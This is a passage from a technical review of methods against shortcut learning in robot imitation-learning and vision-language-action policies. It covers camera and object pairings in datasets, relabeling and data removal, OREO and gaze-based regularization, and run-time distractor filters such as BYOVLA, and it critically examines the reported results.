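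These experiments show which changes help, but not how much variety a real dataset needs, because Xing and colleagues deliberately chose settings near the point where each policy's behavior changed. As long as the two camera ranges don't overlap, the angle still identifies the group, so a policy that relies on the shortcut could fit the data perfectly. Ranges that are wider or closer together make a network less likely to learn the shortcut, but they don't rule it out.

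### A third object filmed from both cameras

Xing and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut from their real-robot example, in which the left camera always went with the tissue bag and the right camera with the snack bag. They added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both cameras, to connect the two halves of the dataset. In a separate attempt, they added computer-generated views.

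| Training data for $\pi_0$ | Shortcut score | Crossed success |
|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object filmed from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object helps because each camera is now paired with two tasks, and only the instruction distinguishes them. If all four pairings have the same number of demonstrations, the normalized mutual information between task and camera falls from 1 to 0.4.

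It doesn't fall to 0, because the new data still don't show either bag from the other camera. A policy could fit all the demonstrations by checking whether the instruction names the third object and, if not, choosing a bag based on the camera. $\pi_0$ evidently did not learn this rule, but another policy might, since policies trained on the same data differ widely in how often they take a shortcut.

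Filming each bag from the other camera would also have added two pairings and removed the correlation completely. Bridging data, such as recordings of the third object, are more useful when that isn't possible, for example when two laboratories have different objects but can both record the same additional one.

The success rates are consistent with 20 crossed trials per policy, with 4, 15 and 11 successes. Adding the third object clearly helped, but the difference between 15 and 11 is too small to show that it works better than generated views. Some of the improvement may also come from extra training at reaching, because the new demonstrations showed reaching as seen from both cameras.

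### Which combinations to film

Suppose a team has three tasks, three camera positions and time for 90 demonstrations. If each task is filmed from its own position, the position fully identifies the task, providing $\log_2 3\approx 1.58$ bits of information about it. The plan below also uses 90 demonstrations but films each task from two positions.

| Task | Left camera | Front camera | Right camera |
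|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cup | 15 | 15 | Test only |
| Pick up the spoon | Test only | 15 | 15 |
| Pick up the sponge | 15 | Test only | 15 |

Each camera now narrows the three tasks to two, so it gives only $1.58-1=0.58$ bits of information about the task. Every pair of tasks shares a camera, so the policy has to distinguish all three instructions to fit the data. The three empty cells serve as a crossed test. If the policy fails there, the team can record demonstrations in those cells too. Recording ten demonstrations in each of the nine cells from the start would reduce the information to 0 bits but leave no new pairing to test.

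The number of demonstrations in each cell matters as much as which cells are filled. If a team already has 30 demonstrations of each task from one camera and adds only five of each from a second, the camera still gives 0.99 bits of information about the task. The real-robot data in *When Vision Overrides Language* were even more lopsided, with one demonstration of each alternative for every 20 of the usual task.

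When the cue is the camera view, breaking the correlation takes less work. A team can record every demonstration with all the cameras at once and use each view as a separate training example, so that each task appears from every view. This doesn't work for a tablecloth or the lighting, which the team has to change between demonstrations. Another option is to keep the cue the same for all tasks, as Xing and colleagues recommend for less important factors. If the camera never moves, the policy can't use its position to identify the task, but it also gets no practice with other views.

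Adding variety to the demonstrations can strengthen a shortcut if the variety is correlated with the task. Xing and colleagues trained MiniVLA on simulated data with two viewpoints, then increased the number to ten by giving each task its own. Crossed success fell to zero on the same test positions and viewpoints. With ten viewpoints, the viewpoint alone was enough to identify the task. With two, it gave only 1 of the 3.3 bits needed, if five of the ten tasks shared each viewpoint.

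The same thing can happen by accident. In CMU Stretch, one of the collections in Open X-Embodiment, the scene and the task change together, so the scene becomes a cue to the task. In Language Table, another of the collections, the lighting sometimes changes, but independently of the task, which Xing and colleagues consider harmless. Operators can reduce the risk by mixing tasks within each recording session, so that a change in the room affects all of them.

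### Editing the recorded images

A team that cannot film again can edit its existing images. Xing and colleagues made the generated views in the earlier table with ZeroNVS, a model that produces a new view of a scene from a single picture. They converted every left-camera image into a right-camera view and vice versa. The recorded arm movement is still correct for the new view because moving the camera doesn't change where the objects are relative to the robot. The edited data therefore include both bags from both cameras. The shortcut that remained may be due to flaws in the generated images.

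Sometimes the target object itself is tied to the scene. Xing and colleagues found that three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment picked up a Coke can in simulation when told to put a spoon on a towel. The spoon task comes from the Bridge collection, while only the RT-1 collection contains the Coke task. To break such links, they swapped objects between scenes in four steps:

1. Cut out the target objects from the first image of every episode with a segmentation model and store the cutouts.
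2. Erase the target from each training image and fill in the background.
3. Paste a different object where the target was.
4. Put the original object back somewhere else as a distractor.

The recorded movement now leads to the pasted object, so the instruction has to name that object.

The real-robot test used 20 demonstrations with a banana on a yellow tablecloth, filmed from the left, and 20 with a watermelon and no tablecloth, filmed from the right. The robot was then shown both fruits and asked for the one that had not been paired with that scene in the demonstrations. Swapping objects in the training images lowered the shortcut score of $\pi_0$ from 0.8 to 0.25. In simulation, with 242 trajectories, the score fell only from 1.0 to 0.68, so the policy still took the shortcut most of the time.

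In the original real-robot demonstrations, only one fruit was on the table, so the policy never had to choose between objects. The edited images broke the link between fruit and scene, but they also showed two objects at once, and the test cannot separate the effects of these two changes. Xing and colleagues report only shortcut scores for this test, not success rates, because precise edits were difficult across different robots and backgrounds. A movement recorded for grasping a banana may not work on a watermelon, so the policy can learn where to go from swapped images without learning how to grasp. Xing and colleagues have not tried either kind of editing on a dataset as large as Open X-Embodiment.

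### Several instructions for one scene

Another approach is to pair the same image with different actions depending on the instruction, as in LIBERO-Goal. Filming several tasks in every scene is the most direct way to get such data, but it takes time.

*CAST* adds alternative tasks to existing demonstrations. From an image in a recording of a robot putting corn in a pot, a vision-language model proposes another feasible task, such as putting the corn on a plate. A second model converts the proposal into a short command, such as "move the corn to the plate". A policy already trained to follow short commands then supplies the action. The new instruction and action join the originals in the training data, so one image has several correct actions, depending on the instruction.

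The team applied this to all 60,000 trajectories in Bridge and obtained 500,000 new instructions with actions. They tested the resulting VLA against a baseline VLA trained without the new data, on six real tasks with distractors in view, ten times each. *CAST* reports both a 27% improvement and a doubling of the success rate, which would both be true if the rate rose from roughly 27% to 54%. The baseline often wavered between two plausible tasks, such as placing the object in the pot or on the cloth.

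The method generates actions but no new images, so the training data include how to start moving the corn toward the plate but not what the camera would see along the way. The policy has to learn the rest from other demonstrations. The method also needs a policy that already follows short commands, so part of the gain may come from copying that policy's skill.

The new labels contain many errors. Eleven people checked labels that the same approach had produced for wheeled robots and judged about 70% of the alternative instructions correct. The most common mistake was a wrong relation between the movement and the surroundings, such as a path that would probably end in a collision. *CAST* does not report an equivalent figure for robot arms.

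Adding instructions without adding actions is less likely to remove a scene shortcut. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to split demonstrations into shorter sub-tasks and write more varied instructions for them, and reports better generalization to new instructions and plans. But each image keeps its one recorded action, so a policy that ignores the instruction can fit the new data as well as it fit the old.

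Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026), in *CounterAlign*, object that relabeling with large models is expensive and carries over those models' weak spatial reasoning. They instead create negative examples by pairing demonstrations with the wrong instructions. For example, they pair a demonstration of putting the bowl on the plate with "put the bowl on the stove". They choose wrong instructions that are related to the original but not nearly identical to it. One network learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, and another learns to tell the demonstrator's actions from the policy's. Their outputs together form the reward for further training on the same demonstrations.

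The table compares this method with $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO-PRO, with success rates in percent averaged over the four suites.

| What changed | $\pi_{0.5}$ | CounterAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Object appearance | 86.0 | 81.0 |
| Object position | 26.8 | 40.8 |
| Wording | 94.5 | 96.8 |
| Task | 24.8 | 41.0 |

The largest gain was for moved objects on the Object suite, from 19% to 51%. Smaller gains, such as 53% to 60% on Spatial, are less certain because scores for the same model can differ by as much between papers. For moved objects on Goal, Kondoh and colleagues report a score for $\pi_{0.5}$ that is 9 points below the one in *LIBERO-PRO*.

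It is also unclear why the method works. The mismatched pairs affect only the reward, which sets how much weight each moment of the real demonstrations gets when the policy trains on them. If every demonstration in a scene shows the same task, a policy that ignores the instruction fits them as well as one that follows it, whatever the weights. The method may therefore depend on scenes that already have several tasks, as in Goal, where success on changed tasks rose from 17% to 46%.

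### Removing the demonstrations that cause failures

Removing data is an option when the correlation is strong but not perfect. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate which demonstrations to remove by giving each one an influence score. Let $\bar R$ be the policy's average result when a success counts as 1 and a failure as −1. The score of a demonstration $\xi$ is the rate at which $\bar R$ would change if $\xi$ received a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ in training:

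$$\Psi(\xi)=\frac{d\bar R}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0}=-\nabla_\theta \bar R^{\top}\,G^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\xi).$$

Here $\ell(\xi)$ is the training loss on that demonstration and $G$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The product $-G^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(\xi)$ estimates how the extra weight would change the policy's parameters, and $\nabla_\theta\bar R$ shows whether that change would raise or lower the average result.

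To estimate $\nabla_\theta\bar R$, the team runs the policy and records the outcomes. The method then estimates how much each demonstration contributed to every action in these trials, adding contributions to successful trials and subtracting contributions to failed ones. A demonstration that made the actions in failed trials more likely therefore gets a low score. The team doesn't have to retrain the policy without each demonstration in turn to get these scores.

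They tested this on a real robot that had to pull a book from a shelf. The demonstrator pulled the book out horizontally if it stood alone, and vertically if another book lay on top, to keep that book from falling. The 120 demonstrations contained 60 of each movement, but the background made a difference.

| Background | Book alone, horizontal pull | Another book on top, vertical pull |
|---|---|---|
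| White | 60 | 20 |
| Dark | 0 | 40 |

Of the demonstrations with a white background, 75% showed a horizontal pull. When tested with that background, a diffusion policy often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top. It succeeded in 44% of 25 trials. After Agia and colleagues used the scores to remove half of the demonstrations, success rose to 84%. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in 140 comparisons.

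Two simpler ways of choosing demonstrations did worse. One trains a classifier to distinguish images of successful trials from images of failed ones. The failures happened when a second book lay on top, so the classifier seems to have associated that book with failure. Removing demonstrations on this basis would leave even fewer examples of the vertical pull. The other method favors predictable movements, so it kept the horizontal pulls and barely improved the policy.

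Removing demonstrations can balance the combinations that already exist, but it can't add missing ones. Taking out 40 of the 60 horizontal pulls would leave 20 of each movement with the white background, so that background would favor neither. The dark background would still always go with a vertical pull, because no demonstration shows a lone book in front of it. The tests used only the white background, so the 84% doesn't measure what the policy would do with the dark one. In the example of the two bags, removing demonstrations would not help, because every demonstration matches the camera cue.

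The scores also depend on which situations the trials include. If the trials had included only lone books in front of a white background, the horizontal pulls would have succeeded and received high scores. A tester should therefore run trials in which the cue points to the wrong action before computing the scores.

Scoring a whole dataset takes about as much compute as training the policy, and the user still has to decide how many demonstrations to remove. In simulation, the ranking of demonstrations stabilized after 25 to 50 trials on two simpler tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder two-arm task. On two other real-world tasks, data that Agia and colleagues selected with a small diffusion policy also improved $\pi_0$, so a team may not need to compute scores for the larger policy.

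Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, presents the same scores as a way to trace a policy's failures to particular demonstrations. If the lowest-scoring demonstrations share a background or camera angle, that feature is a good candidate for a crossed test and shows which combinations to film next.

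## Object-aware regularization during training

A team that can't change its demonstrations can still change how the policy learns from them. In the earlier example of a cup that always stands next to a bowl, the team could hide the bowl in the training images half of the time, so that a policy relying only on the bowl would make large errors on those images. But the team may not know that the bowl is a cue it needs to hide.

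In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem by hiding all kinds of objects at random. Their method, OREO, needs no labels or trial runs.

### How OREO hides whole objects

OREO first trains a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE) on the demonstration images. Its encoder converts each image into a coarse grid of cells, called a feature map, with one vector per cell. An image of 84 by 84 pixels becomes roughly 10 by 10 cells. The VQ-VAE also learns a codebook of 512 vectors $e_1,\dots,e_{512}$, and replaces the vector $h_i$ of each cell with the nearest one:

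$$q(i)=\arg\min_k \lVert h_i-e_k\rVert.$$

A decoder rebuilds the image from these codes, and training makes the rebuilt image as close as possible to the original. Since there are only 512 codes, patches that look alike tend to get the same code or similar ones. When Park and colleagues plotted the codes for several Atari games, objects of the same kind, such as the paddles in Pong, had similar codes.

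The second stage trains the policy with a new image encoder $f$, which starts as a copy of the VQ-VAE's encoder. For each training image, OREO draws a random number $m_k$ for every code, which is 0 with probability $p=0.5$ and 1 otherwise. Cell $i$ gets the mask value $M_i=m_{q(i)}$, so all cells with the same code stay or disappear together. The loss for an image $o$ and a demonstrated action $a$ is

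$$\mathcal{L}(o,a)=-\log \pi_\theta\!\left(a\;\middle|\;\frac{f(o)\odot M}{1-p}\right).$$

Dividing by $1-p$ doubles the remaining features, so their average size matches what the policy receives at run time, when nothing is hidden. The finished policy doesn't need the VQ-VAE. Training took six hours instead of three on 50,000 images.

To see why the codes matter, take a small feature map with a table (T), a gripper (G), a cup (C) and a bowl (B):

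$$\begin{pmatrix} T&T&G&T\\ T&C&B&B\\ T&C&B&B\\ T&T&T&T\end{pmatrix}$$

Ordinary dropout sets individual numbers in the map to zero at random. Even if it removed whole cells, each with probability 0.5, all four bowl cells would disappear in only 1 of 16 cases. In the other 15, at least one bowl cell would remain and show where the bowl is. DropBlock, another common method, removes square blocks of cells. Any 3-by-3 block inside this map that covers the whole bowl also covers the cup.

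OREO makes a single draw for the bowl's code, so the bowl disappears completely half the time. In a quarter of cases, the bowl is hidden while the cup is visible, and the policy has to use the cup to predict the action. With dropout of whole cells, this happens less than 5% of the time.

### Results in video games and simulated driving

Park and colleagues first show that the problem occurs in Pong without any added cue. They trained one policy on normal images and another on images with the score covered. The first policy did poorly when they covered the score, while the second played well whether the score was covered or visible. An unfamiliar image alone therefore does not explain the first policy's failure, and that policy had evidently used the score to predict the actions.

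The main test used 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen as a number, the same kind of cue that de Haan and colleagues had added. A trained game-playing program provided 20 or 50 demonstrations per game. Park and colleagues trained each method eight times and converted the results into human-normalized scores, where 0% is random play and 100% is human performance. The table also includes the same games without the added number. RandomShift moves the training images by a few pixels without hiding any objects in them.

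| Method | Mean, previous action shown | Median, previous action shown | Mean, ordinary games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 73.2% | 44.1% | 82.0% |
| Dropout | 79.0% | 47.4% | 91.5% |
| RandomShift | 88.1% | 47.6% | 91.7% |
| DropBlock | 91.7% | 49.8% | 99.0% |
| OREO | 105.6% | 51.2% | 114.9% |

When the previous action was shown, OREO had the best score in 15 of the 27 games and beat plain behavioral cloning in 25. It led DropBlock by 13.9 points in the mean but only 1.4 in the median, so much of the mean lead comes from large gains in a few games.

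The last column gives reason to doubt that OREO works by weakening the added cue. Drawing the previous action on the screen lowered the mean score of plain cloning by 8.8 points and that of OREO by 9.3. OREO's advantage over plain cloning was about 32 points with the cue and 33 without it. OREO may have reduced the policy's use of cues already in the games, such as the score in Pong, or it may have reduced overfitting. RandomShift, which doesn't hide any objects, still raised the mean by 15 points.

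Park and colleagues also trained driving policies on 150 demonstrations from CARLA, a driving simulator. The table gives success rates in percent, with standard deviations over four training runs.

| Task | Plain cloning | Dropout | DropBlock | OREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 75.0 ± 1.7 | 82.0 ± 8.3 | 74.0 ± 3.5 | 87.0 ± 4.4 |
| One turn | 43.0 ± 9.1 | 59.0 ± 3.3 | 53.0 ± 5.2 | 70.0 ± 7.2 |
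| Navigation | 16.9 ± 7.6 | 30.4 ± 10.7 | 21.7 ± 9.2 | 35.7 ± 10.2 |
| Navigation with moving obstacles | 18.0 ± 4.5 | 26.0 ± 6.0 | 19.0 ± 5.2 | 30.0 ± 4.5 |

OREO clearly improves on plain behavioral cloning, but its lead over ordinary dropout is convincing only for the task with one turn. The driving test also doesn't show which cues, if any, the policies stopped using.

None of these experiments involves manipulation, which Park and colleagues mention only as a possible application. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of OREO on a robot arm.

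### Why hiding objects does not identify the cause

OREO hides the cup as often as it hides the bowl. Only the bowl is visible in a quarter of cases, and in those cases OREO trains the policy to use the spurious cue, because the policy can lower its loss by using the bowl to work out where the cup is.

A linear policy shows the effect. Let $x$ be the cup's distance from its average position. The bowl always moves with the cup, so its distance is also $x$. The policy moves the arm by $w_c$ times the cup's distance plus $w_b$ times the bowl's. With OREO, the average squared error is

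$$\frac{x^2}{4}\Big[(2w_c+2w_b-1)^2+(2w_c-1)^2+(2w_b-1)^2+1\Big],$$

where the four terms stand for both objects visible, only the cup, only the bowl, and neither. The error is smallest at $w_c=w_b=\tfrac13$. If someone then moves the bowl by 20 cm, the arm's target still shifts by about 7 cm, so OREO weakens the policy's reliance on the bowl without removing it.

A deep network can learn more flexible rules, such as "use the cup if it is visible, otherwise the bowl". But "use the bowl if it is visible, otherwise the cup" fits the masked images equally well, because the two objects always indicate the same action in training. Park and colleagues acknowledge that OREO encourages the policy to attend to all objects rather than working out causes. This makes the policy less likely to rely completely on one object, but doesn't identify which object matters.

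The codes may also not match objects. The VQ-VAE learns to reconstruct images, and its loss doesn't require one code per object. If a shiny bowl takes up three codes, OREO hides all of it only one time in eight. If a white cup and a white bowl share a code, they always disappear together, so the policy never has to find one while the other is hidden. These problems seem more likely with the shadows and textures of a real kitchen than with the simple graphics of Atari games.

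Small datasets make it harder to learn good codes. With only five demonstrations per game, OREO no longer beat both dropout and DropBlock, which Park and colleagues attribute to unstable VQ-VAE training. For the eight games in this test, five demonstrations contain very roughly 6,000 to 42,000 images, similar to 50 robot demonstrations of 400 steps each.

Hiding a cell may not remove all the information about the object in it. In OREO's Atari encoder, the listed layer sizes allow a cell to draw on a region 70 pixels wide in an image 84 pixels wide, whereas the worked example assumed that each cell describes only its own patch. The cells around a hidden bowl can therefore still contain information about it. Since the encoder learns together with the policy, it could even learn to copy a useful cue into other cells.

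Many cues in robot data extend beyond a single object. Changing the camera angle or lighting affects every cell, so hiding some cells leaves the cue in the others. A scene shortcut can also involve several objects. If any one of five objects is enough to identify the scene, OREO has to hide all five to remove the shortcut, which happens in only 1 of 32 cases. OREO masks only image features, so it has no effect on proprioception.

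### Using human gaze

Other methods rely on the demonstrator to indicate which parts of the image matter. People tend to look at what they are acting on, so an eye tracker can collect this information without extra work for the demonstrator.

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded the gaze of people playing 15 Atari games for a total of 1,160 minutes. For each image $i$, their method builds a mask from the gaze positions $(x,y)$ in that image and the ones around it:

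$$\bar g_i=\sum_{j=-k}^{k}\alpha^{|j|}\,\mathcal{N}\big((x_{i+j},y_{i+j}),\;\gamma^2\beta^{-2|j|}I\big).$$

Each gaze position adds a round bright spot to the mask, with a radius of about $\gamma=15$ pixels. Spots from earlier and later images are fainter and slightly wider. With $\alpha=0.7$, a spot from five images away has 17% of the full weight. The mask includes later gaze positions because people often look at an object shortly before it becomes important. GABRIL then rescales the mask to values between 0 and 1, written $g_i$.

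To get a comparable map from the policy, GABRIL averages the strength of the image encoder's final features at each position, applies a softmax and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Writing $\phi$ for this map and $N_p$ for the number of pixels, the loss for one image is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{cloning}}+\frac{\lambda}{N_p}\lVert\phi-g_i\rVert^2.$$

The second term penalizes strong features where the person did not look. The finished policy needs no eye tracker.

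Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared GABRIL with OREO and with gaze-modulated dropout (GMD), which uses gaze to decide where dropout is more likely. Unlike GABRIL, GMD also needs gaze data at run time. The table shows the average improvement over plain cloning, as a percentage of plain cloning's score in each game. Each result comes from eight training runs.

| Method | Ordinary games | Previous action shown |
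|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO and GABRIL | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| GMD | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GMD and GABRIL | 22.7% | 32.7% |

OREO and GABRIL help equally in ordinary games. When the previous action is shown on the screen, GABRIL's advantage doubles, while OREO's shrinks slightly. The OREO result agrees with the earlier Atari results, in which its advantage was the same with and without the cue. Combining the two methods helps a lot in ordinary games, but adds only 2.2 points to GABRIL's improvement when the cue is present.

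However, GABRIL doesn't undo most of the damage caused by showing the policy its previous action. In 11 of the 15 games, it still scores lower with that action shown than plain cloning does without it. In CARLA, GABRIL improved driving scores by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones, but only one policy was trained per method. Banayeeanzade and colleagues left OREO out of the CARLA comparison because it trains slowly.

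Gaze shows where a person looked but not which property of the object mattered. In Gerigk and colleagues' tests with purple and green cups, the demonstrator would look at the cup, so a gaze mask would highlight the object whose color is the cue. OREO has the same limitation, because hiding the color also hides the cup. Gaze can also wander to distractors, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that gaze recordings may be noisy when the demonstrator works in an open room.

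Two newer methods replace the eye tracker with a model. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) uses a vision-language model to map the important regions in 25 images from each demonstration, and compares these maps with human gaze in CARLA. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) predicts where a person would look during a manipulation task and trains a VLA's attention to match. Its tests include LIBERO's Spatial suite, where the arrangement of objects already identifies the task, so a higher success rate wouldn't show that the policy relies less on a shortcut. A later section covers a separate approach, penalties that change how much the policy relies on the image compared with the instruction.

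### Markers and spoken hints

CIVIL, the method of Dai and colleagues, lets the demonstrator point out the relevant objects. Before recording, the demonstrator attaches small printed markers to them, and a camera tracks the markers' positions. While steering the arm, the demonstrator also says what matters, for example "pick up the cup". A segmentation model finds the named or marked objects, and CIVIL blacks out the rest of each image. It also paints over the markers so that the policy doesn't learn to depend on them.

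Training then has two phases. In the first, an encoder $f$ and a policy learn from the blacked-out images $y'$, and some of the features from the fixed camera must match the recorded marker positions. In the second phase, $f$ stays fixed while another encoder $c$ learns to produce the same features from the full images $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{causal}}=\sum\lVert f(x,y')-c(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

where $x$ is the robot's proprioception. At run time, the policy uses $c$ and needs no markers, hints or segmentation.

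The second phase can bring the shortcut back. If the bowl is next to the cup in every full image, $c$ can produce the right features from the bowl. CIVIL can optionally add "play data", extra images with the objects in other places, labeled with markers and hints but without demonstrated actions. These images can break the correlation and take less work to collect than full demonstrations. But CIVIL then depends partly on more varied data, as the methods in the previous section do.

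The play data also make one simulated comparison hard to interpret. Dai and colleagues recorded demonstrations of picking up a red block from the left and right sides of a table, then tested the policies with the block in the middle. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded there, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. CIVIL's play data had random object positions, so its second encoder had probably seen blocks in the middle. Most of the other methods did not use these images.

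Dai and colleagues paired relevant objects with irrelevant ones in demonstrations on a real Franka arm. In the cooking task, a tomato can was always nearby when the robot had to stir vegetables, and a sauce bottle was always nearby when it had to scoop meat. The other tasks were pressing a button in front of a yellow cup, picking up a cup behind a bowl, and pulling a bowl that stood behind a plastic carrot. Each policy learned from 10 or 20 demonstrations. The tests broke these pairings, with 9 to 40 arrangements per task and three training runs. CIVIL had the highest success rate on all four tasks.

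It beat two methods, one that used language prompts and one that used cut-out images of the relevant object at run time. The second succeeded in less than 15% of trials on every task, partly because the segmentation model often lost the object when the gripper touched it. The next section covers methods that mask objects at run time, which face the same risk.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the extra effort is worthwhile for non-experts. Ten people each had five minutes to teach the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, once with markers and hints and once without. They recorded about 9 demonstrations with the extra steps and 11 without. Policies trained on seven minutes of the pooled data succeeded in over 77% of trials with CIVIL and about 40% with plain cloning. Nine test arrangements and three training runs would make 27 trials, so these rates are consistent with 21 and 11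 successes.

Removing a shortcut explains only part of this gain. The cup always started in the same place, yet plain cloning failed to pick it up in 48% of trials, compared with 15% for CIVIL. Dai and colleagues say the marker positions helped CIVIL move more precisely. A crossed test would show how often each policy followed the irrelevant objects. CIVIL also depends on the judgment of the demonstrator, who may forget an important object or mention an irrelevant one.

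### Choosing features through trial runs

The robot's own results can also determine which features to keep. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with Causal-ACT, which adapts an earlier method by de Haan and colleagues to ACT, a policy that predicts action chunks.

An image encoder gives ACT 153,600 numbers per image. During training, Causal-ACT uses a random mask to set half of them to zero on average, and it also gives the policy the mask. After training, the robot attempts the task 50 times with different masks. It gets a reward of 1 for touching the cube, 2 for lifting it, 3 for attempting to transfer it and 4 for completing the transfer. A linear regression of the reward on the masks estimates which numbers help, and the policy uses the best mask from then on.

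Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated ALOHA robot, whose right arm had to pick up a red cube and pass it to the left arm. During training, six other cubes were always in the scene, with fixed colors and positions. The researchers removed these six cubes for the test. The table shows the percentage of test trials in which each policy reached each stage, over three training runs with 50 trials each.

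| Policy | Touched | Lifted | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 87 | 54 | 23 |
| ACT, always six extra cubes, colors and positions varied | 75 | 59 | 34 |
| ACT, one to six extra cubes, colors and positions varied | 100 | 98 | 91 |
| Causal-ACT, best mask | 88 | 84 | 82 |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | 91 | 82 | 48 |
| Causal-ACT, nothing masked | 10 | 8 | 2 |

With the six cubes still on the table, ACT completed 89% of transfers and Causal-ACT 96%. Removing the cubes therefore cost ACT 66 points and Causal-ACT only 14. (Chen and colleagues' text gives 88% for Causal-ACT without the cubes, but both of their tables give 82%.)

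The extra cubes never changed during training, so they could not predict which action came next and were not a spurious cue, although Chen and colleagues call ACT's failure causal confusion. ACT also still touched the red cube in 87% of trials, so it usually found the right object and failed later. The test shows that ACT is sensitive to an unfamiliar scene and that Causal-ACT is less so. Showing that Causal-ACT would stop a policy from using a cue to choose its task would require a crossed test.

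Even a random mask raised ACT's success rate from 23% to 48%, which is some evidence that random masking can help a robot arm. These masks remove individual numbers, like ordinary dropout, so the result provides little evidence about removing whole objects, as OREO does. With nothing masked, the success rate was 2%, which shows why OREO rescales its features. Causal-ACT, as described, has no such correction, so the unmasked policy receives about twice as many active features as it did in training.

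The search for the best mask is harder to evaluate. Fifty trials cannot determine the separate effects of 153,600 numbers, so many different masks would fit the rewards equally well. Chen and colleagues also don't say whether the extra cubes were present during those trials. If the cubes were already gone, the search selected a mask using the test scene, and the 82% would overestimate how well the policy handles an unanticipated change. Training ACT with one to six varied cubes worked slightly better and needed no scored trials, but it required new demonstrations.

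## Removing distractors from what the policy sees

OREO hides objects at random during training because it has no information about which ones matter. At run time, the instruction often provides that information. If someone asks for the spoon, a separate program can remove the fork beside it from the camera image before the policy chooses an action. Such filters usually work in three steps:

1. A selector uses the instruction to decide which objects the task involves.
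2. A segmentation model finds the pixels that belong to each object.
3. The filter hides the other objects, paints background over them or drops their vectors, and passes the result to the policy.

Early object-centric policies had to be trained on input that singled out objects. VIOLA (2022) gave a transformer policy the image regions that a pretrained detector proposed as likely objects. GROOT (2023), a different system from the GR00T VLA, used segmentation masks to separate objects from the background. More recent filters can also work with policies that are already trained.

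### Editing only what affects the policy

*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) presents one such filter, BYOVLA ("bring your own VLA"). It needs the policy's outputs but not its weights.

At the start of a trial, GPT-4o receives the first image, the instruction and five examples, and lists the objects and background areas that don't matter for the task. A segmentation model locates them. BYOVLA then blurs one object at a time, or adds noise to one background area, and measures how much the planned movement changes:

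$$\Delta(r)=\frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert a_t^k-\tilde a_t^k\rVert.$$

Here $a_t^k$ is the planned gripper displacement at step $t$ for the original image, and $\tilde a_t^k$ is the planned displacement when region $r$ is altered. $T$ is the number of actions in the chunk, and $K$ is the number of chunks sampled from the policy. If $\Delta$ is at least 2 mm for an object, BYOVLA paints background over the object. If $\Delta$ is at least 1 mm for a background area, BYOVLA tries neutral colors there until $\Delta$ falls below 1 mm.

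In one trial, the robot had to put a carrot on a yellow plate. It succeeded when BYOVLA painted out a towel, an orange and a donut but left a knife and a cup, and it failed when a version of BYOVLA painted out all five objects.

The thresholds need tuning. Octo, one of the two policies tested, samples its actions at random, so two samples usually differ even for the same image. The threshold has to exceed this variation. Hancock and colleagues first estimated a threshold of 5 mm from 60 recorded scenes, then lowered it to 2 mm after trials in their own toy kitchen.

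Octo succeeded at the carrot task in 67% of trials without distractors. Adding five distractors lowered the success rate by 40%, to about 27% if the drop is in percentage points. BYOVLA restored the original rate over 30 trials, but painting out every irrelevant object did not. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo's training images contained clutter, so an image without any was less familiar.

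The second policy, OpenVLA, had to put an eggplant in a pot. Distractors lowered its success rate from 100% to 60%, and BYOVLA raised it by 20 to 25 percentage points. Painting out everything irrelevant gave a gain in the same range, so the evidence that measuring sensitivity helps comes mainly from the Octo results.

These tests provide little evidence about whether BYOVLA stops a policy from choosing the wrong object. The target moved only 1 to 3 cm between trials, less than the width of the open gripper, and the gripper always started above it. The usual failures were closing the gripper too early, missing the object and, for OpenVLA, stopping after the grasp.

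The GPT-4o query takes up to 3 seconds, and segmenting, measuring sensitivity and repainting take about 2 seconds more. Octo alone runs 13 times per second. Hancock and colleagues therefore usually measured sensitivity only at the first step, and repeating the measurement throughout the trial did not help in their static scenes. In a longer task, an object near the destination might affect the policy only once the arm is carrying something, which a measurement at the first step would miss.

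The sensitivity measure could also help find shortcuts. If blurring an irrelevant object strongly changes the planned movement, that object is a good candidate for a crossed test, although the policy may be reacting to the unfamiliar blur.

### Protecting the named objects

A filter must not remove the target. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) presents CGVD, a method designed around this risk. CGVD extracts the spoon and the towel from the instruction "put spoon on towel" and groups them with the robot in a safe set. A distractor set lists categories that may appear as clutter, such as forks, knives and spatulas. A segmentation model, SAM3, then searches for the objects in each set.

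SAM3 may mistake a spatula for a spoon. For each candidate, CGVD takes the confidence that it is a spoon, $\sigma_{\text{safe}}$, and subtracts the highest confidence that it is something in the distractor set, $\sigma_{\text{dist}}$. The result $g$ adjusts the candidate's score:

$$g=\sigma_{\text{safe}}-\sigma_{\text{dist}},\qquad \text{score}=(1+g)\,\sigma_{\text{safe}}.$$

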